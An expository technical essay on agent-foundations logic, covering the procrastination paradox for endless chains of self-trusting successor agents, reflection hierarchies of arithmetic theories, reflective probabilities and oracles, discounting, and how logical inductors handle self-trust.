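Cieśliński and colleagues judge the ω-inconsistency of RKσ to be "almost as bad as full inconsistency", even though the theory is sound for mathematics. This seems too harsh for agents in general. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including every false sentence of arithmetic, so it is useless for calculation. A reactor controller could use RKσ to reason about temperatures and control rods without ever proving a false equation. Even RKσ's theorems about P have some use, since any single proof uses necessitation only finitely many times and its conclusion is true of some assignment.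 But no assignment over the ordinary numbers makes all the theorems true together.

But Cieśliński and colleagues wanted a background theory for testing disputed principles about rational belief, such as van Fraassen's. RKσ is a poor choice for this because its claims about probability already can't all be true, so a philosopher who added another principle to it couldn't learn whether the combination describes any possible agent. RKσ is an equally poor choice for a controller deciding whether to trust its successor's beliefs, because that question is about probabilities, and the soundness of RKσ's mathematics doesn't help to answer it.

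## What does the agent do when it acts on that trust?

An agent that trusts its successors can leave a job to them, but if every successor does the same, nobody does the job. Researchers at MIRI studied this problem as the procrastination paradox. The example uses the button again, now with an endless line of agents numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Agent n can press the button on day n or wait. All the agents gain 1 if any of them ever presses it, and nothing otherwise.

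Every agent follows the same rule: if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, it waits, and otherwise it presses. The rule seems safe, because an agent waits only when it has a proof that the gain is coming. Agent 0 reasons as follows:

- Agent 1 will either press the button or have a proof that some later agent will.
- If agent 1 presses, then an agent after me presses.
- If agent 1 has a proof, its conclusion is true, because I trust agent 1's reasoning. So an agent after me presses in this case too.
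- I have now proved that a later agent will press, so I can wait.

Agent 1 can reason the same way about agent 2, agent 2 about agent 3, and so on, with the result that no agent ever presses the button.

The infinite case matters even though no real line of agents goes on forever. Agent 0 makes its mistake on day 0, when it already has a short proof of something false. The paradox does disappear if the agents know which of them is last, because the last agent has nobody to rely on and presses. But an AI with no planned end date would have to reason about a future of unknown length. A person can see at once that a press has to happen on some particular day, and an account of trust that doesn't capture this is missing part of good reasoning.

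### The theorem behind the paradox

*The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models.

Here "Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ sound" means Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A" for every sentence A. The numbering runs the opposite way from the earlier hierarchy of theories, so T₀ is the strongest. If Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves A, and therefore proves A itself. So each theory proves everything that later theories prove.

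We can prove the theorem by writing the agents' rule in arithmetic. Assume a computer program can list the theories, which an AI would need to do to choose its successors from the series. The diagonal lemma gives a formula Press(n) that PA proves equivalent to "Tₙ does not prove Later(n)", where Later(n) means "Press(k) holds for some k greater than n".

1. Tₙ proves that if Press(n+1), then Later(n), because n+1 is greater than n.
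2. Tₙ proves that if Press(n+1) fails, then Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1). This is the definition of Press.
3. Tₙ proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves Later(n+1), then Later(n+1). This is Tₙ's trust in Tₙ₊₁.
4. Tₙ proves that Later(n+1) implies Later(n).
5. So Tₙ proves Later(n), whether or not Press(n+1) holds.
6. Line 5 applies to every ordinary number n, so by definition Press(n) is false for every ordinary n. Later(n) is therefore false in the standard model, although Tₙ proves it. Every model of Tₙ must contain nonstandard numbers.

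The theories are also ω-inconsistent. T₀ proves that Press(k) holds for some k, but for each particular number m it proves that Press(m) is false, because the proof of Later(m) in Tₘ is a finite object that PA can check. The ω-inconsistency is in the theorems themselves, as with McGee's theories of truth.

This is like a recursion with no base case. The conclusion about day n depends on day n+1, which depends on day n+2, and no day settles the matter directly. A chain of agents is well-founded if it can't continue forever, and well-founded chains avoid the paradox. Suppose the chain ends at T₅, a sound theory with no successor to trust. If T₅ can't prove that anybody presses after day 5, agent 5 presses, and everything the earlier agents proved about a later press is true.

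The paradox doesn't affect a hierarchy in which each successor uses a weaker theory, because that hierarchy is well-founded. However, trust then lasts for only a finite number of handovers. If the handovers never end and every agent fully trusts its successor's theory, the theorem implies that all the theories are unsound.

### How can such a chain be consistent?

It is not obvious that such chains exist. The simplest attempt defines each Tₙ as PA plus every sentence of the form "if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A". Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that theories defined this way are inconsistent. By diagonalization, we can construct a theory U that consists of PA plus the claim that U is sound. U proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. The series U, U, U, … fits the definition, and Sawin and Fallenstein use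 Löb's theorem to show that any two series that fit it prove the same theorems.

A chain can be consistent if its trust depends on a condition that always holds but that the theories can't prove always holds. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) describes such a chain, due to the logician Albert Visser. Each theory Tₙ consists of PA and trust in Tₙ₊₁, on the condition that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every n, so each theory trusts the next.

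The proof that T₀ is consistent starts by reasoning in ZF. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Then Tₙ is PA, Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus trust in PA, and so on back to T₀, which has n layers of trust. ZF proves that every such finite tower is consistent. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent".

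If T₀ were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it was, and from that prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent. If T₁ were inconsistent, T₀ could prove that as well, and would contradict itself. So T₁ is consistent, and the same argument applies to T₂ and each later theory.

By the button argument, PA proves that nobody presses the button on a day when the condition on ZF still holds. T₀ proves that somebody does press it, so T₀ must also prove that the condition eventually fails, that is, that ZF is inconsistent. Agent 0 therefore expects the agents to find a contradiction in set theory one day, after which they will no longer trust their successors and one of them will press the button. In a model of T₀, that day has a nonstandard number.

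### Is it enough to prove the next theory consistent?

Line 3 of the proof used soundness. If Tₙ only proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can't derive Later(n+1) from the fact that Tₙ₊₁ proves it, since a consistent theory can prove falsehoods, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to chains of consistency proofs. According to Łełyk and Walsh, Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that a computer can list an infinite series of sound theories in which each proves that the next is consistent.

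Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs a simple example with self-modifying agents in mind. Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, PA proves for each particular n that n codes no such proof, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Under the same assumption, an argument like the one for Visser's chain shows that all the theories are consistent. They are then also sound, because the only axiom that each adds to PA is true.

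This is enough trust for an agent whose goal is never to destroy the world. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that some action never leads to the world's destruction, but the action would in fact destroy it on day 1,000. If the world is computable, a simulation of the first 1,000 days would show this, and Tₙ₊₁ could prove the simulation's result, which would make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, an agent using Tₙ can rely on any proof in Tₙ₊₁ that an action is safe in this sense. The successors still get weaker, but Fallenstein notes that their proof-theoretic ordinal, one standard measure of a theory's strength, stops decreasing after finitely many steps, because ordinals, which extend counting into the infinite, can't decrease forever.

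The agents can't prove in PA that their chain works in general. Suppose PA proved that every theory in such a chain proves the next one consistent. Let W be the sentence "at least one theory in the chain is consistent". Each theory then proves W. Now reason from PA + W:

- By W, some Tₙ is consistent.
- Tₙ contains PA and proves W, so PA + W is consistent too.

PA + W has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. T₀ contains PA and proves W, so T₀ would be inconsistent as well. Each of Fallenstein's agents can approve its own successor, but PA doesn't prove that every later agent will be able to do the same. Each case is provable but the general claim isn't, as with the agent's knowledge of its own probabilities.

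In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) studied forms of trust stronger than consistency but weaker than full soundness. Their results let us sort goals by the kind of claim an agent has to trust its successor about. In each case, a finite computation can check X.

| Claim | Example of a goal | Can a computer list an endless chain of theories that are right about such claims, each proving that the next is? |
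|---|---|---|
| X holds at every time | The world is never destroyed | Yes |
| X holds at some time | A rocket reaches another star | Yes |
| From some time on, X always holds | A disease disappears for good | No |

The agents in the paradox fail even though pressing a button seems similar to the rocket example. Agent n presses only if Tₙ has *no* proof of Later(n), and establishing that would take an endless search. "Some agent presses" therefore means "for some n, no proof ever turns up", which has the same form as the claim about the disease. Our proof used trust only for claims of this form, so it also establishes the "No" in the table.

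A real agent can't search forever before acting. Suppose agent n searches for n hours and presses the button if it has found no proof. "Some agent presses" now has the same form as the claim about the rocket, so the agents can use one of the chains that exist for such claims. Each Tₙ still proves, by the same five lines, that a later agent presses. But this time Tₙ is right about such claims, so a later agent does press. The proofs must eventually become too long to find within the time limit, so an agent runs out of time and presses.

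Building an AI this way would be odd. Łełyk and Walsh say that known chains generally depend on self-reference or other special tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one entirely from natural theories. They also show that if the chain doesn't have to be one a computer can list, the "No" in the table can become a "Yes", depending on how the theories refer to one another. For a stronger kind of soundness, involving claims about all sets of numbers, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that no endless chain exists, computable or not.

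### The button with reflective probabilities

Fallenstein also worked out a version of the paradox for Christiano's probabilistic logic. In that version, the outer reflection principle gives agents enough trust to procrastinate, even though agents that assign probabilities don't need to prove each other sound.

Suppose all the agents share one coherent, reflective probability assignment. Let Later(n) again mean that somebody presses after day n. Agent n presses if it assigns Later(n) a probability below 1, and otherwise it waits.

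1. Suppose that P(Later(n)) is below 1.
2. Later(n+1) implies Later(n), so P(Later(n+1)) is below 1 too.
3. By the outer reflection principle, the agents are certain that P(⌜Later(n+1)⌝) is below 1. So they are certain that agent n+1 will press.
4. They are then certain of Later(n), which contradicts line 1.

P(Later(n)) is therefore 1 for every n, and every agent waits. Nobody presses, although all the agents are certain that somebody will.

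The mistake resembles the one about the sentence G. The agents are certain that some later agent is less than certain of a press, because an agent would have no other reason to press. But for each agent and each positive integer m, they are also certain that that agent's confidence in a press is above 1 − 1/m. These beliefs are ω-inconsistent. Unlike the agents in Visser's chain, these agents need not expect the press on a nonstandard day. Agent 0 can be certain that agent 1 will press tomorrow, because it thinks agent 1 falls short of certainty by less than any ordinary fraction.

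Lowering the standard from certainty to 99% doesn't help. Suppose pressing lowers the presser's utility by 0.01, so an agent presses exactly when its probability for a later press is below 0.99. If P(Later(n)) were below 0.99, P(Later(n+1)) would be too. The agents would then be certain that agent n+1 will press, which would make P(Later(n)) equal to 1. So every agent is at least 99% confident of a later press, and again nobody presses.

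### The button with a reflective oracle

The third version replaces logic with an imaginary device. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) define an oracle that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" The program may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

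Random answers allow the oracle to handle a program that acts like the liar sentence. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability 0.5, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such programs at once. They use it to construct agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility in a world that contains other agents of the same kind.

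Let aₙ be the probability that agent n presses the button, and let bₙ be the oracle's probability that somebody presses on day n or later. A program can't find bₙ by checking every later agent, because it would never finish. Instead, it checks agent n and asks the oracle about bₙ₊₁. (It can produce a 1 with exactly the probability bₙ₊₁ by picking a binary digit of that number at random, with probability 1/2 for the first digit, 1/4 for the second, and so on. This takes two questions to the oracle on average.)

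The numbers have to satisfy two conditions:

- If bₙ₊₁ is below 1, then aₙ = 1, because pressing guarantees the gain and waiting doesn't.
- bₙ = 1 − (1 − aₙ)(1 − bₙ₊₁), because nobody presses from day n on only if agent n doesn't press and nobody after it does.

Together, the two conditions imply that every bₙ is 1. If some bₙ were below 1, then bₙ₊₁ would be at most bₙ by the second condition, and so also below 1. By the first condition, agent n would then certainly press, so bₙ would be 1, which contradicts the assumption.

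But the conditions don't require any agent to press, since both hold if every bₙ is 1 and every aₙ is 0. Each bₙ is right given bₙ₊₁, but none of them depends on an actual press. An agent that consults this oracle has the same ω-inconsistent beliefs as the original button agent.

The conditions also hold if every agent presses, since an agent that is certain of a later press gains 1 either way. Telling agents to press when they are indifferent could therefore solve the problem, but only if pressing doesn't reduce the gain. If pressing reduces the gain by even 0.01, an agent that is certain of a later press strictly prefers to wait. The conditions then still hold for bₙ = 1 and aₙ = 0, but no longer hold if every agent presses.

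### Does discounting solve the problem?

The agents so far don't care when the press happens. Suppose instead that the press loses 10% of its value with each day of delay, so a press k days from now is worth 0.9ᵏ. Suppose also that whoever presses loses 0.6 by doing so. An agent then gets 0.4 by pressing today and may prefer to wait for somebody else to press.

Suppose agent 0 believes that waiting is worth 0.5, and it waits. If agent 1 also waits, the 0.5 has to come from what waiting is worth to agent 1, which must be 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. For agent 2, it must be about 0.62. If everybody keeps waiting, the required value is about 0.94 on day 6 and 1.05 on day 7. No press is worth more than 1, so somebody has to press by day 7. For the same reason, the agents can't keep passing on any promise worth more than zero forever.

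Discounting removes the false solution because each value would have to be larger than the one before it, and the values can't grow past the maximum of 1. Without discounting, a promise of 1 today needed only a promise of 1 tomorrow. Discounting works as long as the utility function is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future make as little difference as we like. The discount doesn't have to be 10%, or even constant.

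Impatience fixes how the agents act, but it doesn't fix their theories. In the theorem about soundness proofs, Press(n) is a formula of arithmetic, and the proof doesn't depend on what the agents want. A chain of theories in which each proves the next sound will therefore still prove falsehoods, even if the agents using it are impatient.

Discounting also causes problems in ordinary finite decisions. Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite* objects to handling infinite cases with bounded utility or a preference for earlier benefits, because this changes how we rank finite alternatives too. If we discount by 10% a year, saving one life today counts as much as saving about 37,600 lives a century from now. Few people would accept that as part of an AI's goals just to avoid a paradox about an endless line of agents.

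A discount can instead reflect a real risk. If the line of agents has a 10% chance of ending each day, a press k days from now has a 0.9ᵏ chance of happening, and even agents who don't care about timing should weight it by 0.9ᵏ. But this prevents endless waiting only if the risk stays high enough. Suppose the chance of the line ending is 10% on the first day, 5% on the second, and keeps halving. The line then has about an 81% chance of going on forever. Agent 0's promise of 0.5 has to grow a little each day to offset the risk, but it never exceeds 0.5/0.81, or about 0.62. Every agent can therefore consistently believe that waiting is worth more than the 0.4 it would get by pressing, and nobody ever presses the button.

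### Which goals are still exposed?

A goal is exposed if it has no deadline and achieving it later is worth no less than achieving it now. "Cure this disease eventually" is exposed, but "cure it within 100 years" isn't, because an agent in the last year can't leave the work to a later one. A designer could give every open-ended goal a deadline, but would then have to decide how late is too late. If the deadline is distant, the agents might put off the work until the last moment, although that would be a deliberate choice based on true beliefs.

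Goals about preventing something fare differently in the different versions. With Fallenstein's chain of consistency proofs, an agent can trust its successor's proof that the world will never be destroyed. A reflective oracle gives no such protection. Let cₙ be the oracle's probability that no agent destroys the world on day n or later, and let dₙ be the probability that agent n destroys it. The only connection between them is

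cₙ = (1 − dₙ)cₙ₊₁.

The equation holds if every cₙ and every dₙ is 0. Each agent is then certain that some later agent will destroy the world, although none will. This is procrastination in reverse, and it may be more dangerous, because an agent that cares only about whether the world lasts forever, and is certain that it won't, has no reason not to destroy it. The equation also holds if every cₙ is 0 and agent 0 destroys the world.

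## Do logical inductors inherit the problem?

The agents so far have had a fixed set of beliefs or a fixed theory. A logical inductor revises its beliefs every day, so a sentence can be about what it believes on a particular day, and it can later learn whether that sentence was true. If the theory it learns from is sound, it never ends up certain of an ω-inconsistent set of sentences. But it gives weight to nonstandard numbers, which can be enough to make agents that rely on it put off pressing the button forever.

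### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, treats an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence A pays $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. On each day n, the agent quotes a price Pₙ(A) between $0 and $1 for every sentence A and must buy or sell shares at that price.

A program called the deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes theorems of some base theory, which we can take to be PA. For example, on day n it could publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

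A trader is a program that reads the prices up to and including today's and places orders. Its computing time on day n may grow like n² or n¹⁰, but not like 2ⁿ. We value its holdings under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

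Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process outputs the theorem, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on, and its losses before that were limited.

Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and the agent prices A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "A or B" has been proved, the shares are together worth at least $10 on any valuation.

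The size of a trader's order must vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, no price could balance the orders for a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents", because a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it wasn't. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between. The paper's algorithm combines more and more traders into one and searches each day for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

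Many of the results below depend on a theorem called provability induction. If a fast program can write out a list of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃, …, and PA proves all of them, then Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. This holds even if the proofs are far too long to have appeared by day n. If the price of Aₙ were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on such a day, wait for the proof, collect the profit and start again. Likewise, if PA refutes every sentence on the list, Pₙ(Aₙ) approaches 0.

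Theorems like this guarantee nothing about any particular day. We could set every price on day 23 to zero, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because changing finitely many days never makes it exploitable. *Logical Induction* gives no practical bound on how long learning takes, and describes the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

### What does the inductor know about today's prices?

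A program computes the prices, so the language of arithmetic can describe them without a new symbol P. The inductor's introspection theorem resembles the outer reflection principle but allows for two small errors.

Take a list of sentences Aₙ that a fast program can write out, rational bounds a and b, and margins δₙ that shrink to zero, such as 1/n. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

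- if Pₙ(Aₙ) lies between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then on day n the inductor gives "a < Pₙ(Aₙ) < b" a probability above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(Aₙ) lies outside the range from a − δₙ to b + δₙ, it gives that statement a probability below εₙ.

The theorem leaves open what the inductor believes when the price is within δₙ of a bound. That gap gives it room to handle paradoxical sentences. For each n, let Eₙ be a sentence with

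Eₙ ↔ Pₙ(⌜Eₙ⌝) < 0.8.

If the price of Eₙ on day n were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, Eₙ would be true each time. A trader could buy a share, wait for the deductive process to confirm the day's price, and gain more than 21 cents. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, Eₙ would be false each time, and a trader could gain more than 81 cents by selling a share. The same argument works for any margin, so the price approaches 80 cents.

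On a given day, the price might be 79.9999 cents, which makes Eₙ true, so a share bought for about 80 cents will pay $1. Traders can't systematically profit from this, because a continuous trader can't switch from selling to buying across such a small gap. The price is also fair on average, in the sense that the proportion of true sentences among E₁ to Eₙ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

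Unlike Christiano's agent with the 30% sentence, the inductor doesn't need to believe in shortfalls smaller than any ordinary fraction. Its price for Eₙ on day n is an ordinary rational number, either below 0.8 or not. After day n, it can calculate that price, and its price for Eₙ then moves to $1 or $0.

The paper proves this result for thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. Let Gₙ, a dated version of G, be equivalent to "Pₙ(⌜Gₙ⌝) < 1". Its threshold is 1, but we can derive what happens to it from the same criterion.

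- If the price of Gₙ on day n were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy true sentences at a discount without end. The same holds for any other price below $1, so the price approaches $1.
- If the price were exactly $1 on infinitely many days, Gₙ would be false on those days. Consider a trader that sells one share when the price is within 2⁻ⁿ of $1, sells less as the price drops further, and sells nothing once it is 2 × 2⁻ⁿ away. Its losses over all days add up to at most $2. It gains $1 whenever the price is exactly $1, so it would exploit the market.

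So from some day on, Gₙ is true and its price on day n is always below $1. Whereas the reflective agent was certain of G and wrong, the inductor is right about Gₙ and falls just short of certainty, by an ordinary fraction.

### Does it trust its later prices?

Alice, who will be promoted only if she is less than 50% confident of it tomorrow, could at least make her probability today match the average of her possible probabilities tomorrow. A logical inductor does the same in the long run. Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as 2n or 2ⁿ. As n grows, the inductor's price for Aₙ on day n approaches the price it expects Aₙ to have on day f(n). If it quoted 40 cents while expecting to quote 60 later, a trader could buy now and sell then at an expected profit.

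The self-trust theorem goes further. Choose a probability p and give each possible future a weight that depends on the price of Aₙ on day f(n). The weight is 0 if the price is p or less and 1 if it is above p + δₙ, and it rises in a straight line in between. Consider two quantities, as the inductor estimates them on day n:

- the expected weight, counting only futures in which Aₙ is true;
- p times the expected weight over all futures.

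The theorem guarantees that the first quantity is at least as large as the second, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. Dividing both by the expected weight gives a more familiar form of trust, in which the inductor is now at least about 95% confident of a sentence, conditional on later being more than 95% confident of it. This works only if the expected weight doesn't shrink to zero. If the inductor's expectation of becoming that confident does shrink to zero, both quantities vanish and the theorem doesn't constrain its conditional belief.

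To see why the weight has to rise gradually, suppose it jumped from 0 to 1 when the later price reached p = 0.5. Let Lₙ be the sentence "the price of Lₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5", which works like Alice's promotion.

1. PA refutes "Lₙ is true and its price on day f(n) is at least 0.5", so the inductor's probability for it approaches 0. That is the first quantity.
2. The price of Lₙ on day f(n) approaches 0.5, just as the price of Eₙ approaches 0.8. Today's price matches the expected later price, so it approaches 0.5 too.
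3. "The price of Lₙ on day f(n) is at least 0.5" is equivalent to the denial of Lₙ, so its probability also approaches 0.5. The second quantity is p times this, which approaches 0.25.

The sharp version of the theorem would require 0 to be at least 0.25, so it is false. The gradual version avoids this problem. With p = 0.49, for example, the price on day f(n) is eventually so close to 0.5 that the weight is 1. The first quantity is then about 0.5 and the second about 0.49.

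An inductor in Alice's position would therefore give the promotion a probability near 0 if it supposes that its later price will be exactly 50 cents, but about 0.5 if it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents. It can predict an outcome better than its future self when the outcome depends on that self's exact confidence, and otherwise it defers to its future self's estimate.

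### Which kind of ω-inconsistency does it have?

A claim about the inductor's probability for a particular sentence on a particular day, such as "P₁₀₀(A) < 0.8", concerns a finite calculation, so PA proves or refutes it. The inductor's probability for the claim therefore converges to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. This holds for every day and every sentence, including paradoxical ones.

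A logical inductor's prices on a given day need not be coherent. It could price a sentence and its negation at $1 each, so it makes more sense to ask whether its certainties are ω-inconsistent in the limit than on that day. The price of each sentence A converges to a limit, P∞(A), because a trader could otherwise profit from endless swings by buying low and selling high. The paper proves that P∞ is a coherent probability assignment over the base theory.

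By the non-dogmatism theorem, P∞(A) is above 0 unless PA refutes A, and below 1 unless PA proves A. The reason is that a trader with $1 could buy one share of A for at most 50 cents when the price falls below 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents when it falls below 25, and so on. It could never lose more than its dollar. If the price fell to zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares. If PA doesn't refute A, some valuation would always assign each share a value of $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

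PA doesn't refute "PA is inconsistent", so P∞ assigns that sentence some positive probability. But it assigns probability 0 to "n codes a proof of 0 = 1" for each particular n. P∞ therefore violates the Gaifman condition, and the gap for this sentence equals the probability it assigns to "PA is inconsistent".

We can also derive that P∞ gives the standard world probability zero. A program with a halting oracle can compute P∞ to any precision. Suppose P∞ gave positive probability to the complete list of arithmetical truths. Then, after conditioning on finitely many of those truths, the complete list would have nearly all of the probability. The program could find every other truth by comparing each sentence with its negation and choosing the more probable one. Anything computable with a halting oracle is definable in arithmetic, so arithmetical truth would be too, which contradicts Tarski's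 theorem.

Even so, P∞ doesn't assign probability 1 to any false sentence. By coherence and non-dogmatism, it assigns probability 1 to the theorems of PA and to nothing else, and these theorems are all true of the ordinary numbers. So there is no property F for which P∞ assigns probability 1 both to "some number has F" and, for each number n, to "n doesn't have F". This is the mildest of the three cases, in which an assignment only gives weight to nonstandard models.

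A logical inductor inherits any ω-inconsistency in its base theory but doesn't add any. An inductor over RKσ, the theory with countably additive probability, would converge to probability 1 on every theorem of RKσ, and those theorems are together ω-inconsistent.

### Does the limit know itself?

P∞ assigns probability 1 to the correct statement of each sentence's price on each day, but it can't do the same for statements about its own probabilities. Any coherent assignment that satisfies the outer reflection principle assigns probability 1 to every sentence in some ω-inconsistent set. P∞ over PA does not do this, so it must violate the principle.

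The sentence G shows where the violation occurs. P∞ is definable in arithmetic as the limit of the prices, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G∞ equivalent to "the limiting probability of this sentence is below 1". The following is a derivation from the theorems above.

1. If PA proved G∞, its limiting probability would be 1, so G∞ would be false. PA proves nothing false, so it doesn't prove G∞.
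2. By non-dogmatism, P∞(G∞) is below 1, so G∞ is true.
3. Since G∞ is true, PA doesn't refute it either, and P∞(G∞) is above 0.

Suppose that P∞(G∞) is 0.7. Outer reflection would require P∞ to be certain that this value lies between 0.69 and 0.71. P∞ would then also be certain of G∞, which contradicts the assumed value of 0.7. Instead, P∞ assigns probability 0.3 to G∞ being false. The inductor therefore doubts a true sentence about itself, but it isn't certain of a false one, as the reflective agent was.

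The doubts come from nonstandard numbers. A claim about the limit covers all days, and in many of the worlds P∞ gives weight to, the prices change again on some nonstandard day.

This can make the inductor wrong about its own limiting probabilities, even for the simplest sentences. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) adds a clause to the usual algorithm that sets all prices to zero forever if the deductive process ever finds a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, this never happens, but the clause lets PA prove that every price has a limit. PA also proves that the limiting price of "0 = 0" is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. An inductor that ended up 90% confident in PA's consistency would therefore expect its limiting probability for "0 = 0" to be about 0.9, even though it would already be almost certain that 0 = 0.

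This clause also connects G∞ to Löb's theorem. If PA is inconsistent, the limiting probability of G∞ is 0, so G∞ is true. If PA is consistent, G∞ is true exactly when PA doesn't prove it. Assuming PA can prove the limit theorems, these two facts let it prove that it proves G∞ if and only if it proves its own inconsistency. G∞ is then equivalent to "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". This has the form □A → A, and by Löb's theorem PA can't prove it.

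Garrabrant asked, as an open question, whether some other inductor over PA could do better. PA would have to prove that the inductor's price for each sentence has a limit, and the price would have to approach the limit the inductor expects. A commenter suggested that the algorithm could respond to a contradiction by continuing with an arbitrary consistent set of sentences, but he later marked a step of his proof as false.

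G∞ restricts such an inductor but doesn't seem to rule it out. If the inductor gave G∞ a limiting probability of 0.4, it would assign a 60% chance to the limit being exactly 1. Its expected value for the limit would then be at least 0.6, which doesn't match 0.4. The same argument excludes any limiting probability below 1/2. A probability of 0.6 can work, because a 40% chance of a limit of 1 and a 60% chance of a limit that averages 1/3 give an expected limit of 0.6.

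### A partial answer to Löb

An inductor over PA can't become certain that PA is consistent, since PA doesn't prove it. The paper doesn't even show that the inductor's limiting probability for PA's consistency is high. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows.

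This follows from provability induction. For each n, PA could prove the claim by checking every proof of that length, and a fast program can write the claim down without calculating f(n). The inductor learns the pattern long before anybody could do the checking. In the same way, an inductor over PA learns to trust stronger theories such as ZFC if they are consistent. But it also learns to recognize inconsistent theories when a fast program can list them, even if their shortest contradictions are very long.

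We can derive a result closer to what the reactor controller needed. Let Aₙ be the claim that some action bₙ keeps the reactor from ever melting down, and consider the sentence

"if PA proves Aₙ in at most f(n) symbols, then Aₙ."

PA proves this for every n. Either a proof of that length exists, in which case PA proves Aₙ, or none exists, which PA can prove by a finite check of all proofs of that length. So if a fast program can list the actions, the inductor comes to assign these sentences probabilities near 1.

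A controller that relies only on proof can prove these sentences too, without going through every proof its successor might find. But its proofs generally get longer as f(n) grows, whereas the inductor learns to be confident of the nth sentence by day n, however fast f grows. Still, the inductor's confidence is guaranteed to be high only from some unknown day on.

Without the limit on length, Löb's theorem applies again. P∞ assigns probability 1 to "if PA proves A, then A" only when PA proves that conditional, and therefore A itself. For any other A, P∞ assigns the conditional a probability below 1, though that probability can still be high.

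The reflective agent couldn't learn to trust itself because it gave probability zero to the claim that it was coherent and reflective. The inductor avoids this difficulty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that it is easy to condition non-dogmatic beliefs on anything not yet refuted. If an inductor over PA conditions on the sentence "PA is consistent", it becomes a logical inductor over PA plus that sentence. Conditioning again on the consistency of this larger theory gives an inductor over a still stronger one. But somebody has to supply each new axiom, because the inductor never becomes certain of one from PA's theorems alone.

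### The button with an inductor

Suppose the endless line of agents shares one logical inductor over PA, and agent n consults the prices of day n. This case seems to have no published analysis, so the arguments below are derived from the theorems in *Logical Induction*.

As before, Later(n) means that somebody presses after day n. If pressing lowers utility by 0.01, agent n presses when Pₙ(Later(n)) is below 0.99 and waits otherwise. Could infinitely many agents press?

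1. Suppose they do. Then Later(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove it by simulating the agents until the next press.
2. A fast program can write out the sentences Later(n), so by provability induction Pₙ(Later(n)) approaches 1.
3. From some day on, Pₙ(Later(n)) is above 0.99, so nobody presses. This contradicts the assumption.

So only finitely many agents press. After the last press, every agent waits because it is at least 99% confident, wrongly, that another agent will press. If no agent ever presses, every agent makes this mistake.

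An early agent may press because the inductor hasn't learned anything yet, in which case the agents get their gain by luck. The theorems don't guarantee this, and they don't seem to rule out the possibility that every agent waits.

The agents' mistaken confidence in another press depends on nonstandard days. Let m be the day of the last press. P∞ gives Later(m) a probability of at least 0.99, but it gives probability 0 to a press on each particular day after m. *Logical Induction* proves that an inductor learns not to expect a non-halting program to halt within any computable number of steps. A program that searches for a press after day m never halts, so the agents become almost certain that it won't find one within, say, 2ⁿ steps, where n is the current day. Yet they remain at least 99% confident that it will find one eventually.

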